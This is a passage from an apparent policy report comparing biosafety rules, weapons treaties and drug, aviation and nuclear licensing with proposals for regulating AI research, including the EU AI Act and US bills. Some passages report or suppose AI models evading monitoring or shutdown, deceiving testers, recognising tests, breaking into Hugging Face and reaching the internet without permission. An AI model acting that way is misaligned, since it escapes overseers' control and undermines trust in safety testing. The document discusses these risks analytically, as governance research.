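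In December 2026 the policy is in force, but the review bodies and guidance needed to carry it out are still due in stages. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy extends the guidance deadline to January. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to form their review committees. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until both the board and the guidance are in place.

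### Research without federal money

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception. It controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. A company without federal funding could alter a pathogen not covered by the programme with little federal oversight.

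The 2014 rules only encouraged institutions without federal life-science funding to comply. The 2026 policy goes somewhat further by requiring a university with any such funding to look for dangerous projects that a foundation or company is paying for, and to report them to its main federal funder every year. A start-up with no federal grants still doesn't have to report anything, although under the policy poor oversight may count against it if it later applies for federal money.

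According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 854, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, but the board's reviews would also be limited to federal funding. Grants let the government quickly regulate university biologists without legislation, but fifty years later it still has no equivalent way to regulate other researchers.

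### Ron Fouchier's export licence

Fouchier's experiments were finished before any government tried to restrict them. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that he and Kawaoka publish without the details that would let others repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding, and the board reversed it in March 2012.

The Dutch government did have a legal power, because European Union rules require a licence to export certain dangerous pathogens and the technology for producing them. Officials decided that sending Fouchier's final manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, would be an export. Fouchier objected and at first said he would publish without permission, but he applied for a licence in April and received it that month. The paper appeared in full in June.

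His employer, the Erasmus Medical Centre, went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied, because the research had a practical aim and the paper added new knowledge to what others had published. The centre appealed, and in July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence.

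After three years of litigation, Dutch virologists still did not know whether they needed permission to publish. American rules, by contrast, do not restrict most university research that scientists intend to publish. If a practical aim is enough for research to lose its exemption, as the Haarlem court reasoned, most AI research would lose it once officials put the subject on the control list, because nearly every paper on training methods aims at a system that works better.

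The licence also came late, after the altered viruses had been made in Rotterdam and other scientists had heard about the results at a conference. Officials could still have delayed the paper. A rule on publication can slow the spread of a method, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an accident in the laboratory where the method was developed.

### Two treaties

Two treaties ban whole classes of weapons that rely on dual-use materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 189 members and no inspectors.

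The chemical treaty sorts substances into three schedules according to how much peaceful use they have:

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some civilian uses, such as an ingredient of mustard gas that also goes into inks.
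- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now a raw material for plastics.

Countries declare the plants that handle more than a set quantity of these chemicals, and inspectors visit those plants. The quantity is lower for chemicals on the stricter schedules. A plastics factory can therefore keep using phosgene as long as it reports its output and lets inspectors in.

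The schedules guide inspections, but the treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. This general ban mattered in Syria, where investigators concluded that the air force had attacked towns with chlorine, which is on no schedule because the world needs it to clean water. The Novichok nerve agents were also unlisted when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Members added them to Schedule 1 twenty months later, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

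By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all stockpiles declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. They have been much less successful with secret programmes. Syria kept part of its arsenal after joining in 2013, and no member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

The biological treaty bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It has no schedules, so whether work is legal depends on its purpose, and it does not mention research. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites to work on anthrax, smallpox and plague under the cover of civilian science. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than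 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of honest companies. Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days, in equipment that vaccine makers also use. Koonin ranked biology between nuclear weapons and AI in how easily outsiders can detect a breach.

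Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still discussing verification. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group has spent four years on this and six other subjects. After its August session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 conference.

| | US policy on biological research, 2026 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
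|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
| Trigger | Seven effects, in any biological agent, with serious possible consequences | Intent to make a weapon; for inspections, three schedules and set quantities | Types and quantities with no peaceful justification |
| Detection | Researchers' own declarations, with audits | Declarations and inspections | None of its own |
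| Enforcer | Agencies that give out grants | An international inspectorate and member states | Member states |
| Effect | 40 projects paused since 2025 | All declared stockpiles destroyed; some secret programmes continued | No country admits to having such weapons; the Soviet programme continued for about two decades |

### What a list would look like for AI

A rule on AI research could copy the two-part test of 2012, covering an experiment only if it involves a listed model and is intended or likely to produce certain effects.

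| In biology | A counterpart in AI | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A listed agent | A model above a stated number of training operations, or one that has failed a test for help with weapons | Developers release new models every few months, and better methods make small ones more capable |
| Making an agent easier to spread | Training a model to copy itself to other computers | Ordinary skill with software provides much of this ability |
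| Making an agent resist treatment | Training a model to evade monitoring or shutdown | Safety researchers do this deliberately, to learn how to prevent it |
| Making an agent more harmful | Making a model more capable in general | Most frontier research has this aim |

A rule that applied only to research that both used a listed model and produced a forbidden effect would avoid much of the overreach in the Sanders bill's precursor clause. Small programs would be exempt because they would not be on the list, and a hospital that used a listed model would be exempt because it would produce none of the forbidden effects. MIRI's draft treaty instead restricts categories of method, so it has to cover researchers who have never used a powerful model.

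The comparison is weakest in the last row of the table. Few biologists set out to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a government can forbid this and leave nearly all other biology unrestricted. AI research, however, normally aims to make systems more capable. A list could still single out narrow effects such as self-copying, but it would not slow the general progress that worries many supporters of regulation more.

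Biologists also usually know what they are starting with. Ebola had killed people long before officials listed it, and it will be much the same virus in twenty years. Nobody knows that much about a new AI model in advance, so officials could list only existing models or use size as a proxy. The 2026 biology policy avoids a similar problem by letting scientists design organisms on a computer and applying the ban when they propose to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor AI's use in biology without banning it. AI research has no later step at which to apply a ban, because the finished model is itself a file on a computer.

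AI chips are a better match for the chemical treaty's Schedule 3. Industry uses them in huge numbers for lawful purposes and could keep them if it declared large stocks, much as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. But counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, just as recording phosgene deliveries does not reveal what experiments a chemist is running.

The American biology rules depend mainly on federal research funding. A university that loses its NIH grants may have to close laboratories, so it will accept a lot of paperwork to keep them. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers. The government could attach research rules to its own AI contracts, but a company that found the rules too burdensome could give up the contracts and continue its research.

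## Safety approval of drugs, aircraft and AI products

Governments have leverage even over companies that take no public money, because they can forbid the sale of a product until its maker shows that it is safe. Drugs and aircraft need this approval before they can be sold, and nuclear plants need a licence before they can run. In all three industries, the regulator also controls research once an experiment could hurt people.

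### How a drug reaches the market

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the mixture. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that a drug works.

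A new drug now goes through six steps:

1. Scientists test the substance in the laboratory and on animals, for which they do not need the FDA's permission.
2. The company sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials. It may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
3. An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, must approve the trial.
4. The company tests the drug on 20 to 80 people to find a safe dose, then on up to several hundred patients, and finally on as many as several thousand.
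5. FDA scientists examine the data, usually for about a year, and approve or reject the drug for a particular use.
6. The company reports side effects after the drug goes on sale, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

A chemist can invent new molecules without permission, but needs approval from both the regulator and an ethics board before giving one to a volunteer. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It checks that volunteers understand the risks, and it can stop a trial. Unlike the American rules on dangerous biology, these requirements also apply to companies without federal grants.

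A drug company bears the burden of proof when it seeks approval, so weak evidence keeps a drug off the market. The burden is lighter at the start of human trials, which may begin if the FDA does not object.

Trials can miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a trial of this size would have no cases 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

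Starting a drug trial with only a few volunteers limits the harm if earlier tests were misleading. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure after their first dose of TGN1412, an antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys, but no one else was harmed. If an AI system escaped during its first test, the harm might be harder to contain.

### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion target

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to prove to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design is safe. Early in the process, they agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, by calculation, ground test or flight test. If the design has a feature that no existing rule covers, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The process can take five to nine years. In the meantime, engineers can work on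 designs without permission, but they need an experimental certificate to fly a prototype.

The best-known target is for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give it as a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. It applies to each kind of failure separately. Regulators started from an older record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, a tenth of them due to faults in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic faults:

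10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

Nobody can directly test whether a system meets a limit of one failure per billion flight hours, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead measure the failure rates of parts and calculate how often combinations of them will fail. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, which is within the limit. But if 1% of those failures have a cause that disables both systems, the probability rises to about 10^-7, a hundred times the limit.

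The calculation also depends on correctly judging which failures are catastrophic. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had classified this malfunction as less than catastrophic, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Aviation regulators ask manufacturers to trace every software requirement to the code that fulfils it and to test that code thoroughly. They do not normally ask for a software failure rate, because code doesn't wear out the way a pump does. A neural network would be hard to certify by tracing requirements to code, since its behaviour comes from billions of parameters and no group of them corresponds to a written requirement.

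### Nuclear plants

A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant in the United States must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the site and the design are safe. It can apply for permission to build and later for permission to operate, or for one licence covering both. It submits a long analysis of possible accidents, which the commission's engineers and an independent committee review. A university also needs a licence for a small research reactor, even if it never sells electricity.

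After the plant opens, the commission stations resident inspectors in offices on the site. They report to the commission and can enter any part of the plant without notice. They can check whether staff are skipping maintenance ten years later, which an analysis written before construction cannot show.

According to Koessler and colleagues, British regulators consider a plant unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

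Strict licensing can also contribute to an industry's decline. American utilities cancelled nearly all the reactors they ordered after 1973. Rising interest rates and weak demand for electricity explain part of this, but delays and changing safety rules made the plants more expensive.

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Harmful or useless medicines | Crashes caused by bad design | Releases of radiation |
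| Trigger | First dose to a volunteer; sale | First flight of a prototype; passenger service | Construction and operation |
| Main test | Trials on people | Calculation, ground tests and flight tests | Analysis of possible accidents |
| Detection | Inspections and reports of side effects | Inspections and accident investigations | Resident inspectors |
| Enforcer | FDA and ethics boards | FAA | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
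| Effect | Safer medicines, some of them delayed | Fatal airline accidents are rare | Few serious accidents; few new plants |

### What AI lacks

Most specialists would accept the result of a large clinical trial, but AI has no equivalent safety test. A company can ask a model thousands of dangerous questions and hire people to trick it, but a good result may mean only that the testers missed something or that the model recognised it was being tested.

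Drug regulation began without an agreed test. The 1938 law required evidence of safety but did not specify controlled trials, and the FDA did not define an "adequate and well-controlled" study until 1970. Companies had good reason to develop better tests, because they could not sell a new drug until they had persuaded the regulator. This is an argument against waiting for the science of AI testing to mature before passing a law. However, the FDA's definition came 32 years after the law, and few people who worry about advanced AI think there is that much time.

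AI models also have no fixed intended use. The FDA approves a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, whereas the same model may write a poem, diagnose a rash and manage a company's servers. Koonin rejected pre-release safety tests partly for this reason. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other illnesses, which makes the difference smaller. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for such uses. But the drug stays the same, while an AI company may change its model every few weeks and customers connect it to new tools.

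Finally, nobody can measure a model's failure rate well enough before release. Suppose a company runs 30,000 realistic test conversations and sees no dangerous failure. By the same arithmetic as in the drug trial, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. If customers hold 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 dangerous failures daily. An average rate is also a poor guide to what happens when an attacker keeps trying until the model fails.

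Aircraft engineers compensate for an unreliable part by adding a second one. AI companies do something similar when they use one model to monitor another, but two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. If they do, multiplying their failure probabilities, as engineers do for independent aircraft systems, greatly underestimates the risk that both will fail.

### Stating how much risk is acceptable

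Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, asked whether regulators could set numerical limits for AI. With a risk threshold, for example, regulators might require that a model add no more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

They compare thresholds based on training computation, capabilities and estimated risk. Training computation is easy to measure early but predicts danger poorly, so they would use it only to select models for closer examination. Capabilities predict danger better and could determine which precautions a model needs. Risk estimates address society's concerns most directly but are still highly unreliable.

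They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. For example, a regulator might decide that a model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by at most 0.1 percentage points. If experts think that 20 groups a year might attempt one, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 percentage points. The experts would then estimate what score on a test of laboratory skills corresponds to that much help, and the developer would have to add safeguards to any model that reaches that score.

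Every step after the first involves guesswork. If 200 groups would try instead of the estimated 20, a model that just passed would carry ten times the permitted risk. But officials would have written down their estimate of 20, so critics could dispute it. A capability threshold alone may rest on similar guesses that nobody has stated.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds would give companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Someone also has to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much safety measures may cost and how to handle uncertainty. They consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers, but urge companies to start experimenting. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They could define these by capabilities rather than probability, and most of the companies that have set thresholds have done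 so.

### Starting with principles

A law can also begin with a general duty and add detail as regulators learn. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) contrasts a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a particular procedure. Rules are easier to enforce than principles and make it clearer what companies must do, but they adapt less well to change and encourage box-ticking.

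They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how companies apply them, and adding more rules later. Some duties could be specific from the start. In terms of Schauer's road signs, the law would begin with "drive safely" and add speed limits once officials knew which speeds were dangerous.

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list so that readers can disagree with them:

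- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing quickly
- many safety practices are new
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and information
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules
- developers can cope with legal uncertainty

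The fifth and sixth assumptions are hard to combine. An official who lacks the expertise to write a good rule may also be unable to tell whether a company's explanation is sound. The company would then in effect decide what "safe" means, although the fourth assumption gives a reason not to trust it with that decision. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up expertise urgently, and their plan would be risky without that expertise.

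### The EU AI Act as product-safety law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses the same method as EU product-safety laws on toys, lifts and machinery. After an assessment against legal requirements, the maker declares that the product complies and puts a CE mark on it. For most AI products the maker does the assessment itself, so the Act is less demanding than drug approval, in which officials examine the evidence before any sale.

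The Act bans a few practices outright, including manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour and, except for medical or safety reasons, reading employees' emotions at work. These bans apply to products and uses, and the Act does not ban any line of AI research.

"High-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loans, must have risk management, documentation and human oversight. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document how they built a model, give information to companies that build products on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

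Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model is above this threshold has the burden of persuading the Commission that it is an exception. The threshold will become outdated, like any other compute threshold, but the EU can correct for that in two ways without passing a new law. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable, and it can change the threshold itself. In California, only the legislature can change the state's threshold.

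### What researchers may do under the Act

The Act has two research exemptions. The first covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a physics institute could use such a model every day to search for new particles without falling under the Act. The second covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, including work by commercial laboratories.

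The second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company that wants to test a high-risk system on job applicants, for example, generally needs a testing plan, the applicants' informed consent and approval from a national authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can usually go ahead. These rules closely resemble those for drug trials, but they protect the people who take part in a test and do not help if a model in a data centre breaks into somebody else's computers.

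The Act is unclear about powerful models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper argued that such use may count as "putting into service", which would end the exemption. Under a recital in the Act's preamble, duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company could reply that a recital cannot override an article, and that a model it uses to write training code is still part of development.

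A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be before training ends. This suggests that the Act reaches some models during development, despite the exemption. But a company that never intended to sell the model might argue that it had nothing to report.

### Enforcement and delays

Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53.

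The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office briefed an advisory forum on incidents and on the automation of AI research, so European officials are at least following the subject.

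Regulators find it harder to follow AI development when companies do not have to tell them much in advance. After OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, describes new channels through which the public, business customers and whistleblowers can report breaches. National authorities do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, but the report notes that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point.

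The EU has postponed many of the rules on those systems. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Euronews (2025) reported that it would affect tools for analysing CVs and marking exams. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists additions, including new bans and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

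| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | In force; since 2 December 2026 also covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | In force; older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
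| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* that the EU delayed the rules for these systems because it wanted technical standards and supporting bodies in place first. The standards would tell makers in detail how to meet the Act's general requirements. The EU had passed a law that depended on agreed tests before anyone had written them, and the tests were not ready by the original deadline. This supports the sceptics' point about missing tests, although the delay covers hiring and lending software, which they usually consider easier to regulate than other AI, and not the duties for the largest models.

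### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

American law does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 to change that. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the bill would create a licensing system for advanced models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Independent organisations would test each model, and the developer could release it only after approval. They say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

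| | EU AI Act, for the largest models | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Systemic risks from general-purpose models | Dangerous advanced models |
| Trigger | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Release of an advanced model |
| Detection | Notification, documents, incident reports and official evaluations | Tests by independent organisations |
| Enforcer | The AI Office | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
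| Effect | Information requests since August 2026 | None: introduced in December 2026, not law |

The MONITOR Act would move the burden of proof to the developer, as in drug approval. How much the developer must prove, however, depends on how demanding the tests are. If the testing organisations compete for customers, a developer may choose the most lenient one, and the regulator would have to watch the testers as closely as the models.

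### Models that never go on sale

Approval at release comes too late to prevent some of the dangers of AI research. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and uses it for six months to design the next one. In July it applies to sell the first model, and in September the regulator refuses because the model deceives its testers. By then the successor exists, and the rejected model has written much of the successor's training code. The company loses some revenue but can keep using both models internally. Thieves could also have copied either model before the regulator's decision.

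A strict test at release might encourage companies to keep their best models in-house. If approval takes months and internal use needs none, a company may earn more by using a model to speed up its own research than by waiting for approval to release it. Fewer outsiders would then examine the most capable systems.

Drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators avoid this gap because their rules apply before a product is sold. A drug company cannot give an untested medicine to its own staff, and an aircraft manufacturer cannot fly an uncertified prototype over a city, even if neither product is on sale. Proposals for "an FDA for AI" that would only require a test before release leave out the part of drug regulation that applies to research.

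Some American proposals do cover internal use. A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in September, asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). Schiff's essay that month, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Such monitors could see what a company did with a model before the company applied to release it.

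The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, because government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of their work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting work would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take effect after 18 months.

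A rule on internal use needs an event as clear as a volunteer's first dose in a drug trial. Legislators could name the moment when a company first gives a new model access to the internet, to its own code or to the controls that start a training run. Company systems record such permissions, so an inspector could check the dates. "Deployment" would be a poor choice, because internal use often has no clear start. A rule based on access would still miss a model that obtained it without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they found their own way onto the internet. Evaluators would therefore also have to check how securely a company confines a model during testing.
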